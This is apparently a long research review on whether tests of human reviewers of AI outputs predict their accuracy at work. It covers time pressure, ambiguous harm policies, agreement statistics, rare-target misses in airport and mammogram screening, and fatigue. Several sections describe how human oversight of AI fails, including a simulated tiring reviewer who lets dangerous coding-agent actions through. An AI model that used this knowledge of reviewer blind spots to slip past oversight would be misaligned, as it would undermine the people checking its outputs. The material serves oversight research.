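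Evidence from chess is more encouraging about rankings, because the best players at normal speed were mostly also the best when hurried. *The effects of speed on skilled chess performance* (Burns, 2004) found that results in games of five minutes per player accounted for up to 81% of the variation in players' ratings, a correlation of up to 0.9. If reviewers were similar, an unhurried test could rank them well for a rushed job but still badly overstate how many errors they would catch.

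Reviewers may differ from chess players, though, who learn from the result of every game and many of whom practise at high speed. The chatbot contractor gets so little feedback that they are less likely to develop fast, reliable recognition.

The closest evidence on reviewers comes from Rosbach and colleagues' study of pathologists. Reliance on the AI was about 0.06 lower with each step up in experience (for instance, from 5–10 years to 10–15), which is roughly as much as the countdown raised it. Rosbach and colleagues did not test whether the countdown affected experienced pathologists less, and only two participants had under five years of experience, too few for a reliable comparison of experts with novices.

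### What a laboratory time limit captures

Rosbach and colleagues point out that time pressure in a hospital usually comes from the number of cases, not from a time limit on each one. A pathologist with many cases can spend ten seconds on an obvious specimen and five minutes on a difficult one. A fixed countdown prevents this, so experiments that use one may overstate how much accuracy people lose when they are busy.

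Letting reviewers choose how to divide their time helps only if they choose well. In the earlier example, a reviewer who spent 30 seconds on every response caught 13 of the 20 harmful ones. If the reviewer could tell at a glance which half of the pile contained 18 of them, spending 60 seconds on each response in that half and accepting the rest would catch 14. That is only one more, but with about half the false alarms. If the reviewer had no idea which half was riskier, the same method would catch eight, five fewer than spending equal time on every response. A test that sets a separate time limit for each item can't show whether a reviewer would choose well.

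In the workplace, reviewers can often pass a doubtful item to a colleague. Participants in the alien, hotel and pathology experiments had to answer every time, so they got some items wrong that a workplace reviewer would have referred. A referral can prevent harm only if the colleague has time to look at the item.

Errors also have different consequences in the laboratory and at work. The alien experiment paid a flat $7, with a $3 bonus for the best performer in each group, while a pathologist's error can lead to the wrong cancer treatment. Deductions in the hotel experiment slowed people down, which suggests that higher stakes can make people more careful. But when an employer counts finished items every day and rarely discovers a missed error, reviewers have a stronger reason to be quick than to be careful.

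Emergencies differ from countdowns and quotas because the situation gets worse while people think. A fire commander who waits for more information may lose the building. In the experiments, the aliens, hotel reviews and tissue images did not change while people decided, so the results provide little evidence about reviewers who must decide whether to stop an AI system while it is acting.

A final difference is that people at work have time to form habits. In their first experiment, Swaroop and colleagues switched the timers on and off every five minutes for 159 participants. People who had worked with the timers stayed fast after they were removed. This is probably why the researchers found no significant difference in how often the same people followed faulty advice with and without timers. *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision* (Swaroop, Buçinca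 and colleagues, 2025) also reports signs that people learn different strategies depending on the kind of AI help they saw earlier. A reviewer who has spent months under a quota may therefore rush even when a test has no time pressure, and so behave more as reviewers do on the job than a careful newcomer would.

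## What happens when it is unclear what counts as harmful?

More time helps a reviewer only if careful reading can settle whether a response is harmful. For many chatbot responses it can't, and two reviewers with plenty of time could still label the same response differently. How often they disagree depends heavily on their instructions, so a test with a detailed policy can greatly overstate how consistent reviewers would be with a vague one.

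### Three kinds of ambiguity

Sometimes the reviewer lacks information about the user or the situation. *SimBench* (2025), a test of how well language models can simulate people's answers, reprints a conversation in which a chatbot asks a person whether they are going to be okay. The person says yes, and the chatbot soon adds, "You don't have to talk to me if you don't want to though." This remark is harmless if the person is fine but could discourage someone in distress from asking for help, and a reviewer can't tell from the text which is the case.

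A vague policy can leave a reviewer unsure even when the facts are clear. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, found that when a user brought up a harmful topic and the chatbot asked a friendly follow-up question instead of refusing, some raters marked the response unsafe, since a question can invite the user to go on. The expert label was "safe", but the policy didn't clearly cover the case. Policies also change. If a company tells reviewers in June to start flagging these questions, following that instruction will count as an error on a test written in May.

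People may also disagree about values. In another conversation that Oesterling and colleagues describe, a user argues that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The chatbot talks warmly about the wonders of nature and asks, "Have you seen Mount Everest?" Millennial raters considered this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. The two groups may simply disagree about whether a chatbot should correct people.

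A vague policy can be hard to distinguish from a conflict of values. Oesterling and colleagues, for example, treat changing the subject as a policy gap in one analysis and a difference in values in another. A company could settle the Mount Everest case with a rule, but someone would have to decide whose view the rule follows.

Some disagreement is error. Several raters marked conversations unsafe because the user had said something harmful, although their task was to judge only the chatbot's reply. Clearer instructions could prevent these errors, but they look the same as conflicts of values in a count of disagreements.

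### How Cohen's kappa measures agreement

The share of items on which two people agree can be misleading. If two reviewers each flag a random 10% of responses, they will agree on 82% of them without reading a word. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

where *pₒ* is the share of items on which they agree and *pₑ* is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them flags. Here is an invented example with 100 responses.

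| | B flags | B passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| A passes | 5 | 65 | 70 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

The reviewers agree on 85 responses. By chance, both would flag 0.30 × 0.25 = 7.5% and both would pass 0.70 × 0.75 = 52.5%, so *pₑ* is 0.60. Kappa is therefore 0.25 / 0.40, or about 0.63.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. By a common but arbitrary convention, 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". Reviewers with substantial agreement can still often disagree about what to flag. Of the 35 responses flagged by at least one of these two reviewers, only 20 were flagged by both.

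Kappa also depends on how common flags are. Suppose that at work each reviewer flags five of 100 responses, including two that both flag. They now agree on 94 responses, but kappa drops to 0.37 because they would agree on 90.5 by chance. A kappa from a test in which half the items are harmful therefore can't be compared directly with one from a real queue. A high kappa also doesn't show that the reviewers are right, since they may make the same mistakes.

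### How much do people agree about harm?

Detailed instructions can make people far more consistent. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20, each with different instructions. Each group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which works for more than two people.

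| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

People were no more consistent when given the short definition than when asked for their opinion. A company with a one-paragraph policy could therefore get much less consistent reviews than a study with detailed guidelines, even if the reviewers were equally able.

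Employers can write detailed guidelines too. Röttger and colleagues mention that in 2021 a whistleblower shared 300 pages of rules for Facebook's moderators. They add that people need enough time on each item to look up the rules. A reviewer with 29 seconds per response has to rely on memory instead.

Recent studies of AI outputs report agreement between these extremes. In *IndicSafe*, kappa between the human labels and an AI judge was 0.71 for prompts asking for harmful instructions, but 0.56 for deliberately tricky or ambiguous prompts. *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) examined whether language models give dangerous advice when their source documents conflict. It reports a kappa of 0.66 for its human validation, but its automated judges agreed with people much less, at 0.12 to 0.38, and overestimated the danger by a factor of 2.1 to 3.7.

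Researchers can also avoid the ambiguity by asking an easier question. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) told people to label a response "compliance" if it contained substantial content that directly resolved an unsafe request, and "refusal" otherwise, even if it was nonsense. People can do this without deciding whether the response would hurt anyone. A contractor who has to judge harm may do worse than such a test suggests.

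### Do different groups of people see different harms?

Most datasets have only three to five ratings per conversation, too few to compare groups of people. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States rate the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, such as rating suspiciously fast, which left 104 ratings of every conversation. Just over 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

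White raters were the most likely to agree with one another, and multiracial raters the least. On a different measure of agreement, Latine raters agreed most.

Later datasets also keep individual ratings. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100, using their own values. People who had seen more abuse online gave higher ratings, while more educated, male and liberal raters gave lower ones. But personal traits alone explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the researchers included combinations of traits, compared with 27% for features of the prompts.

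A company therefore can't predict much about a reviewer's judgements from a few personal details, and Oesterling and colleagues warn against using group differences to predict an individual's decisions. Li and colleagues studied prompts rather than responses, and reviewers applying a detailed policy would probably disagree less than people giving their own opinions.

Research on AI-generated images has found group differences too. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), women gave higher average harm scores than men. Scores also depended on whose harm the question asked about. Latinx raters gave an average score of 0.81 for harm to themselves and 1.20 for harm to others. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), a similar dataset, also asks about the two kinds of harm separately. A reviewer whose policy says only "harmful" has to guess whether it means harmful to the reviewer or to others.

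### When a majority vote counts as the correct answer

Many studies settle disagreements by majority vote and then measure accuracy against the result. Suppose all reviewers agree on 70 of 100 responses and split 60% to 40% on each of the other 30. On average, a reviewer will match the majority on the 70 and on 18 of the 30, for an accuracy of 88%, but the 12 "errors" may all be defensible minority opinions.

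If the researchers remove the 30 disputed responses, the same reviewer scores 100%, but at work the reviewer still has to judge them. Li and colleagues say that safety datasets tend to include too many clear cases, which has much the same effect as removing disputed ones. For *PluriHarms*, they instead aimed to take 64% of their prompts from the middle of the harm scale.

The choice of ground truth can change who looks unreliable. The expert label and the raters' majority vote differed in 34% of the DICES conversations. The expert said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe" in 30% of all conversations, and the reverse was true in 4%. The table is based on the assumption that the experts called half the conversations unsafe, which is roughly what the researchers aimed for when they chose them.

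| Label that counts as correct | Whose judgements are scored | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's | Raters' majority | 40% | 8% |
| Raters' majority | Expert | 83% | 39% |

The raters let through most of the responses that the expert considers unsafe, so if the raters' labels were the standard, the expert would be raising far too many false alarms. The experts here write the guidelines for raters, so their labels are the better standard for testing whether people apply the company's policy, but they are less clearly the right standard for deciding what the public would find harmful.

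Oesterling and colleagues later analysed the same conversations to find out why raters and experts disagreed. They built a simple model of each rater's choices and looked for rules that the rater seemed to follow but the expert didn't. In these models, a rule can only make a response more likely to count as unsafe. The method can therefore explain why some raters were stricter than the expert, but it explains little about the much more common cases in which the expert was stricter than the majority.

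They also found that most demographic groups rated some conversations unsafe that the overall majority rated safe. An employer that scored reviewers against the majority would count these judgements as false alarms.

### Which actions by an AI agent are risky?

AI agents can edit files or run commands on their own, and it can be similarly unclear which of their actions should wait for a person's approval. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, collected 125 actions by coding agents, many chosen because they were hard to classify. Examples include installing a software package and releasing code to a test server. Turan personally labelled 42 actions as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block.

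A language model then labelled the same actions while playing three characters: one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Fleiss' kappa for the three was 0.52. The cautious and strict characters agreed fairly well (0.71), but the pragmatic one agreed less with both (0.42 and 0.47). The pragmatic character called 87 actions safe, while the cautious one called 45 safe. The characters' majority vote matched Turan's own labels 74% of the time.

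This shows that attitudes to risk can nearly double the number of actions that count as safe, at least for a language model. It is weak evidence about how much people would disagree, partly because Turan assigned the characters different attitudes.

The paper's title refers to a separate simulation of a tiring reviewer. This reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 25 actions, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further action until reliability reaches 20%. When the agent's software sends this reviewer 64% of actions, 42% of the dangerous ones get through, compared with 57% when it sends every action. Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumed pattern of fatigue, which nobody has fitted to real reviewers.

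### The work that a forced choice removes

Naturalistic decision making (NDM) researchers study settings with vague or conflicting goals, where experts such as fire commanders must first work out what is going on. *Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) describes something similar on Wikipedia, where moderators may look into a user's past behaviour, IP address and related activity before deciding.

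A test that shows participants one response and two buttons, "harmful" and "safe", leaves out the work of deciding what counts as harmful. Participants can't look anything up, ask what the policy is for, or say that the question has no answer yet.

*CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) found that context significantly changed people's judgements of whether a request was safe to answer. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* page, each of 450 harmful-looking requests came with one safe and one unsafe context, and about 21 people judged each combination.

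In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested health and financial advice from three chatbots. An AI judge with no information about the user rated the advice 5 out of 7 ("safe"). Given the profile of a highly vulnerable user, it rated the same advice 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). The researchers didn't check these ratings against human ones, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. Adding personal details to the user's question, as real users might, didn't fully close the gap between the two ratings.

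Supplying such details can also make a test misleading. If participants know the user's circumstances, the test will probably overstate the hit rate of a contractor who sees only the conversation.

### Can clear rules and second opinions solve the problem?

Employers can also reduce ambiguity by improving the policy, letting reviewers escalate hard cases and having several people decide together. Chen and Zhang tested two remedies with crowd workers who rated how toxic 50 Wikipedia comments were. Showing raters the earlier comment that each comment replied to reduced ambiguity, meaning raters' own uncertainty, by 25.7% for the most ambiguous tenth of comments. Guidelines that small groups of workers wrote after a discussion reduced disagreement by 11.2% for the most disputed tenth.

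A tenth of 50 comments is only five, and extreme scores tend to fall when measured again. But each score fell significantly only with the remedy aimed at it, so chance probably doesn't fully explain the drops. Across all 50 comments, the new guidelines had no significant effect on ambiguity or disagreement. Employers would therefore need to work out which cases are ambiguous and why.

Many volunteer moderators already consult one another. For *Venire*, Koshy, Choi and colleagues (2024) interviewed eight Reddit moderators. All had taken steps to prevent disagreements, and five had asked a colleague for a second opinion. Most thought disagreements were rare, but one pointed out that moderators seldom know about each other's decisions.

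Koshy and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which moderators judged old comments from large Reddit communities. Pairs of moderators disagreed on 13% of comments in one study and 23% in the other. Their judgements differed from the original decisions more often, 26% to 28% of the time. These moderators reviewed people's comments, not AI outputs, but the figures suggest that agreement between reviewers in a study can overstate their agreement with decisions made on the job. The reason is unclear, but the original moderators may have known more, been in a hurry or applied an older version of the rules.

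Group review takes time, so Koshy and colleagues built a program to predict which cases moderators would disagree about. In their simulations, a second person judged each of these cases and a third broke any tie. With a large set of toxicity ratings, sending a third of cases to a group made decisions almost as consistent as sending all of them. With a real Reddit rule and a smaller set of ratings, 60% of cases had to go to a group. Both simulations counted a decision as consistent if it matched the majority of raters, so the results don't show whether the groups made better decisions.

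The chatbot reviewer has 1,000 responses a day. A colleague working at the same speed would need almost five hours to give a second opinion on 60% of them, plus time to resolve any ties. Delay also matters. One moderator told Koshy and colleagues that a decision after three days would come too late to matter.

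## What changes when failures are rare and reviewing goes on for hours?

Only 20 of the chatbot reviewer's 1,000 daily responses are harmful, while researchers often make a quarter or half of their test items faulty. People tend to miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Tests are also much shorter than a working day. The best evidence on long sessions comes from airport security, where time spent screening seems to affect how readily people flag a bag more than how well they recognise a threat.

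### Rare targets are easier to miss

In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, people searched displays that somewhat resembled X-rayed luggage. They missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007).

Targets are even rarer in some jobs. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers for every 1,000 women screened in North America.

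A change in the response criterion, the amount of evidence a person needs before flagging, can produce this effect on its own. Take the reviewer who catches 80% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.12. Suppose that after days of mostly harmless responses the reviewer becomes strict enough to flag only 1% of them. If sensitivity hasn't changed, then

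z(hit rate) = d′ + z(false alarm rate) = 2.12 − 2.33 ≈ −0.20

which is a hit rate of about 42%. The reviewer now misses about 12 of the day's 20 harmful responses instead of four.

Reviewers may be right to become stricter about what they flag when harmful responses are rare. If misses and false alarms matter as much as before, the appropriate criterion when 2% of responses are harmful is 49 times stricter. This reviewer would then flag about 0.1% of harmless responses and catch only 16% of harmful ones. A company that finds this unacceptable has to tell its reviewers how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

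The 42% also depends on the assumption that harmful and harmless responses vary equally in how suspicious they seem. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, found that this assumption fails for luggage. In her experiment with professional screeners, d′ was higher when threats were rarer. Rarity is unlikely to have made the screeners better and faster at finding threats. More likely, bags with threats vary more in how suspicious they look than harmless bags do, because some threats are obvious and others are well hidden. Buser estimated that z(hit rate) changes by only 0.65 for each change of 1 in z(false alarm rate). With that slope, the stricter reviewer would catch about 56% of harmful responses. Harmful chatbot responses also range from blatant to subtle, so 56% may be the better guess, but it is still far below 80%.

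### Do people notice the targets they miss?

Fleck and Mitroff suspected that many misses were slips. If nearly every answer is "no target", people may press that key before they can stop themselves, even though they have seen the target.

To test this, they asked 20 young adults to look for a tool, such as a hammer, among up to 18 everyday objects on a screen. Each person did 1,400 searches in about 80 minutes. Half the participants could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

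| Displays that contained a tool | Misses, no corrections allowed | Misses, corrections allowed: first answer | Misses, corrections allowed: final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

People who could correct their answers fixed most of their misses on the rarest tools. People who couldn't correct their answers still slowed down after a miss, although nobody had told them they had missed anything, which suggests that they often realised their mistake.

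Fleck and Mitroff's experiment was too small to support their conclusion that prevalence has no effect on errors when people can correct themselves. Final misses still rose from 4% to 10%. With ten people in the group, that rise could be due to chance, but it could also be a real effect.

The results are also compatible with a stricter criterion for reporting a tool, because hasty key presses and stricter judgements can produce the same totals. Among people who couldn't correct themselves, false alarms fell from 0.70% to 0.06% as tools became rarer. By the simple formula, d′, which measures how well people can tell whether a tool is present, was about 3.7 at all three levels of prevalence, although the lowest false alarm rate is based on only about six mistakes.

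But hasty slips may not explain every miss. In another experiment, Wolfe's team gave people "speeding tickets" for answering too fast. People slowed down but still missed many rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff suggested that people might have just waited before starting to search. In 2009, Michael Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe let people correct their answers while searching simulated luggage, which is harder than finding a hammer among toys, and the prevalence effect remained.

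Eye movements also show that some misses happen before anyone presses a key. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rarer. They can't remember a target a second later if they never looked at it. Mitroff later worked with Adam Biggs to study players of a phone game about airport security, who were poor at finding extremely rare items, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

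An undo button would therefore help the chatbot reviewer with some errors, but not with a dangerous sentence that they skimmed past.

The pace of work may also matter. People in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment took under three seconds per display. Airport screeners take about three to five seconds per bag, while radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray scan. Fleck and Mitroff cite a large 2003 laboratory study by David Gur and colleagues in which prevalence had no significant effect on radiologists' accuracy. The chatbot reviewer has 29 seconds per response, which is closer to the radiologists' pace, but some of the responses are long.

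### Newly trained airport screeners

The people in most of these experiments were not professionals. But in 2013 Wolfe and colleagues reported on 125 newly trained US airport screeners, who took part during their final evaluation. The screeners searched simulated bags in five blocks. In the first three, at most 5% of bags contained a threat, and screeners didn't learn whether their answers were right. In the fourth, half the bags contained a threat and screeners got feedback. The fifth was like the first three.

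The screeners found a larger share of the threats in the fourth block than in the first three, so their training had not removed the prevalence effect. They were also more willing to report a threat in that block. Some of the improvement may have come from the feedback, which changed along with the number of threats, or from practice, since everyone did the blocks in the same order.

Earlier laboratory experiments had given the researchers reason to try this. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven remedies that Wolfe's team tested in 2007, including slower responses and having two people search together. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more of the rare targets. The bursts also led to more false alarms, so they seem to have worked at least partly by making people more willing to report a target.

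### Does the effect occur with text and AI outputs?

There is some evidence that the prevalence effect also occurs in reading, which is quite different from searching a picture for a knife. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) had people do simulated clerical work with 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were cyberattacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate, although each person at that rate saw only about three. Sawyer and Hancock point out that as automatic filters make attacks rarer, people become more likely to miss the ones that get through. The same could happen to chatbot reviewers when a developer makes the chatbot safer.

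People who label images to train AI systems also show the effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, the students missed an average of 51% of those images. A majority vote of seven students did even worse, because voting makes errors more likely when most voters are wrong.

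Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 people on an app where users compete for prizes by labelling medical images. In every group, 20% of the unlabelled images showed cancerous cells. Mixed in were images with known answers, on which people got feedback, and the researchers set the share of these showing cancerous cells at either 20% or 50%. When 20% of the feedback images were cancerous, people missed roughly 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells among the unlabelled images. When 50% were cancerous, people missed fewer but raised more false alarms. Feedback items can therefore change a reviewer's criterion even if the rest of the work stays the same.

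No experiment seems to have tested whether people miss a larger share of a modern AI system's errors when those errors are rarer. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 participants worked on programming tasks with an AI agent whose code was correct, visibly broken or faulty in a way that the available checks didn't reveal. They readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the hidden faults, even when they felt confident. In earlier interviews, one regular AI user described the effect of repeated successes: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another said that an invented citation "snapped me out of it" and reminded them to verify things. These accounts suggest that people who rarely see an AI fail will check it less, but the experiment didn't vary the overall share of faulty code to test this.

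A reviewer might check less without being careless. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who wants to minimise the total time spent on checking, repairs and the consequences of missed errors. Let *q* be the share of drafts that contain an error, *κ* the average time needed to find an error, *R* the time to repair it, and *c* the time lost later if the worker misses it. Checking is worthwhile only if *q* is above

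*q*† = *κ* / (*c* − *R*)

and the best checking time is then *κ* ln(*q*/*q*†). A worker who follows this rule catches a share 1 − *q*†/*q* of the errors. In Lijo's example, finding an error takes 5 minutes, repairing it takes 10 and missing it costs 600, so *q*† is about 0.85%.

| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 minutes | 98% |
| 2% | 4 minutes | 58% |
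| Under 0.85% | None | None |

Even this perfectly rational worker would catch far fewer errors at work than in a test where half the drafts were wrong. Lijo tested the model only on AI reviewers, so we don't know whether people behave this way. The AI reviewers mostly checked either everything or nothing instead of gradually checking less. When Lijo told them that errors were ten times rarer than they were, they checked less and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of documents, compared with none when they knew the true rate.

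Companies currently have to guess how much a test score would fall if errors were rarer. In a test of *EduPanel* (2026), an AI system that rates teaching videos, experts checked ratings of which about a quarter were deliberately wrong. They caught 44% of the wrong ratings and objected to 10% of the correct ones. By the simple formula, experts with the same sensitivity who objected to only 1% of correct ratings would catch about 12% of the wrong ones.

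### An hour of X-ray images

EU rules allow airport screeners to inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, after which they must take a ten-minute break or do another task. Buser thinks the limit probably comes from laboratory research on vigilance, in which people watch a screen for an occasional faint signal and often start to do worse after 15 to 20 minutes. But the signals in those experiments tend to disappear within moments, so a brief lapse is enough to miss one. An X-ray image stays on the screen until the screener decides, and a chatbot response usually stays there until the reviewer decides.

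Buser and colleagues therefore tested the limit in the laboratory and then at an airport. In the laboratory study (2020), 71 professional screeners inspected images of bags for an hour in each of two sessions, several weeks apart. Half the bags contained a gun, knife or bomb in one session, and one in eight did in the other. Some screeners took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes, and the rest worked straight through.

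In the field study, published in 2023, 22 screeners at a European airport could inspect passengers' bags for up to an hour at a time, while 19 colleagues kept to about 20 minutes. The study lasted four months and covered about 250,000 images in the longer sessions. The researchers calculated hit rates from just over 6,000 fictional threats that the airport's software inserted into the images.

| | Laboratory study | Field study, longer sessions |
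|---|---|---|
| Session length | 60 minutes | 35 minutes on average, up to about 60 |
| Images with a known threat | 50% or 12.5% | About 2.4% |
| Hit rate over time | No significant decline | Declined only when screeners inspected many images per minute |
| Readiness to flag over time | Rose when half the bags contained threats, fell when one in eight did | Fell slightly |
| Distress | Higher without breaks | No significant difference from colleagues with shorter sessions |

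Both studies suggest that screeners can work at a normal pace for much longer than 20 minutes without losing their ability to find threats. In both, screeners gradually became more willing to let bags through when threats were rare. In the laboratory, most of this shift occurred between the first and second 20 minutes, and then it levelled off. The researchers had told screeners in advance how common threats would be, but the screeners seem to have adjusted fully only after experiencing it.

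The field evidence is weaker on whether screeners' ability stays the same. The airport recorded how many bags screeners rejected, but not how many of those rejections were mistakes, so the researchers couldn't calculate sensitivity. When the pace was high, hit rates, rejections and inspection times all fell together. Buser interprets this as screeners saving effort, but they may also have lost some sensitivity.

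Screeners in the field study could also stop when they felt tired, so those still working after 50 minutes were probably the ones who felt fine. A company that forced everyone to continue might see a larger decline. Screeners considered about 32 minutes ideal and said that continuing became difficult after about 39. Differences between individuals explained much more of the variation in hit rates than time and pace did.

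An earlier field study by Renata Meuter and Philippe Lacherez, which Buser describes, also found a decline only at a high pace. When screeners inspected more than 5.4 images per minute, their hit rate fell by two percentage points over sessions of up to 30 minutes. The chatbot reviewer handles only about two responses per minute, but reading a response takes longer than inspecting an image, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

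There is much less evidence about a whole working day. Buser also describes a laboratory study by Ghylin and colleagues in which screeners worked through four one-hour blocks. In the fourth hour they were faster, caught fewer threats and raised fewer false alarms than in the first, but a standard measure of sensitivity had not declined.

### Mammogram readers after a break

Hospital records show a similar pattern over a much shorter time. In *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms*, Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues (2012) examined four years of records from an English screening centre, where seven readers had judged more than 170,000 cases. They counted any gap of over an hour as a break and looked at recall rates, the share of women a reader wanted to call back for further tests.

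The recall rate was 2.3% higher in the first ten cases after a break than in the next ten. This could mean 2.3 percentage points, which would be a large difference given that readers' overall rates ranged from 3.6% to 5.9%, or a relative increase, which would be only about one extra recall per 1,000 cases.

Readers seem unlikely to have been tired after ten cases. They may have returned from a break more willing to recall women, then become less willing again as they saw one normal scan after another, much as the screeners did. The records can't confirm this because they included too few cancers to show whether readers were also missing more of them.

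Taylor-Phillips and colleagues tested whether two readers would catch more cancers if they went through the same batch in different orders, so that they wouldn't both be tired for the same cases. In 2016 they reported that, in a randomised trial with about 1.2 million women, this made no difference to how many cancers were found. If readers do miss more cancers late in a batch, the effect is probably small.

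### A one-hour test with half the items harmful

At 29 seconds per response, a reviewer can judge about 125 responses in a one-hour test. If 2% were harmful, as at work, the reviewer would see two or three harmful responses, far too few to estimate a hit rate. Making half of the responses harmful solves this problem but gives the reviewer a reason to flag more readily than at work.

Suppose a company gives its reviewer such a test, measures an 80% hit rate and a 10% false alarm rate, and expects the same rates at work. It will forecast four misses and 98 false alarms a day. If the reviewer instead wrongly flags only 1% of harmless responses, there will be about ten false alarms and nine to 12 misses, depending on which slope is right. The company would probably be pleased to see so few false alarms, but they are a sign that the reviewer is missing more harmful responses than the company forecast.

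Because somebody checks every flag, the company can measure the false alarm rate at work and combine it with the sensitivity from the test to estimate the hit rate. But the estimate will be too high if reviewers also read less carefully when harm is rare, as the eye-movement studies suggest they might. The ranking of reviewers is also less certain, because one reviewer may become more reluctant to flag outputs than another with the same test score.

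A longer test wouldn't necessarily be more realistic. When half the bags contained threats, the professional screeners raised more false alarms in the second 20 minutes than in the first. A reviewer in a similar test may also flag more readily as it goes on, but in a real queue the same reviewer would probably flag less readily over time.

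## When the same people were measured in tests and at work, did the tests predict?

The best evidence comes from people who read mammograms, the X-rays used to screen for breast cancer. Like the chatbot reviewer, they go through a long queue of mostly harmless items and decide which to flag, which for them means recalling the woman for more tests. They also have something close to a ground truth, which the chatbot reviewer lacks, because a biopsy can settle a suspicious case and a second reader catches some of the misses.

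Several screening programmes test their readers, so researchers can compare each reader's test scores with their record at work. The scores only weakly predict which readers find the most cancers. Findings are mixed on whether readers do better or worse in a test than in the clinic.

### The same mammograms in the clinic and in a test

Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008), in *The "Laboratory" Effect*, asked nine experienced radiologists to reread mammograms that they had judged in the clinic, mixed with others that none of the nine had seen. The radiologists performed significantly better in their original clinical readings than in the test. They also differed less from one another in the clinic, so an employer who relied on such a test might overestimate the gap between its best and worst readers.

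Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They had ten expert readers in New South Wales each reread 200 cases that the reader had reported in the previous few years. Five judged their cases twice, at least four months apart, once in their usual clinic and once in a laboratory that imitated it. Both times they could see each woman's earlier mammograms, as they would at work. The other five worked in the laboratory without the earlier mammograms.

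The researchers measured how well each reader's ratings in the test agreed with the original report, using Kendall's coefficient of concordance, *W*. It runs from 0 to 1, but it is easy to misread. For two sets of ratings,

*W* = (1 + *r*) / 2

where *r* is the rank correlation between them. Two completely unrelated sets of ratings would therefore give a *W* of about 0.5. The last column below is our conversion.

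| Comparison | *W* | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical report and test in the clinic | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Clinical report and test in the laboratory | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Clinical report and laboratory test without earlier images | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| Same laboratory test taken twice | 0.77 | 0.54 |

The last row comes from five other readers, who took one of the tests twice under identical conditions. They agreed with themselves only a little better than the ten readers agreed with their own clinical reports. Much of the disagreement between test and clinic therefore seems to be ordinary inconsistency, which would appear even if the test reproduced the job perfectly. This baseline is rough, though, because it comes from only five readers and one set of images.

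Soh, Lee and colleagues found in *Mammography test sets* that whether readers worked in a clinic or a laboratory did not affect their performance as a group.

In the 2013 study, overall accuracy tended to be higher in the tests than in the clinic, the opposite of what Gur and colleagues had found. Soh and colleagues suggest that the radiologists in Gur's study did better in the clinic because they could use software that marks suspicious areas (computer-aided diagnosis), which the test didn't include. A test of chatbot reviewers could likewise understate their performance if it took away a search tool they normally use.

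The higher accuracy in the 2013 tests may also come from how the researchers chose the cases. They built each set from about ten cancers the reader had caught and ten the reader had missed, which fixed the clinical hit rate near 50%. A reader who had missed some of those cancers through a momentary lapse would probably do better the second time, wherever they took the test. The five readers who took one set twice had a median hit rate of 70% both times. So we can't tell from this study whether tests generally inflate hit rates.

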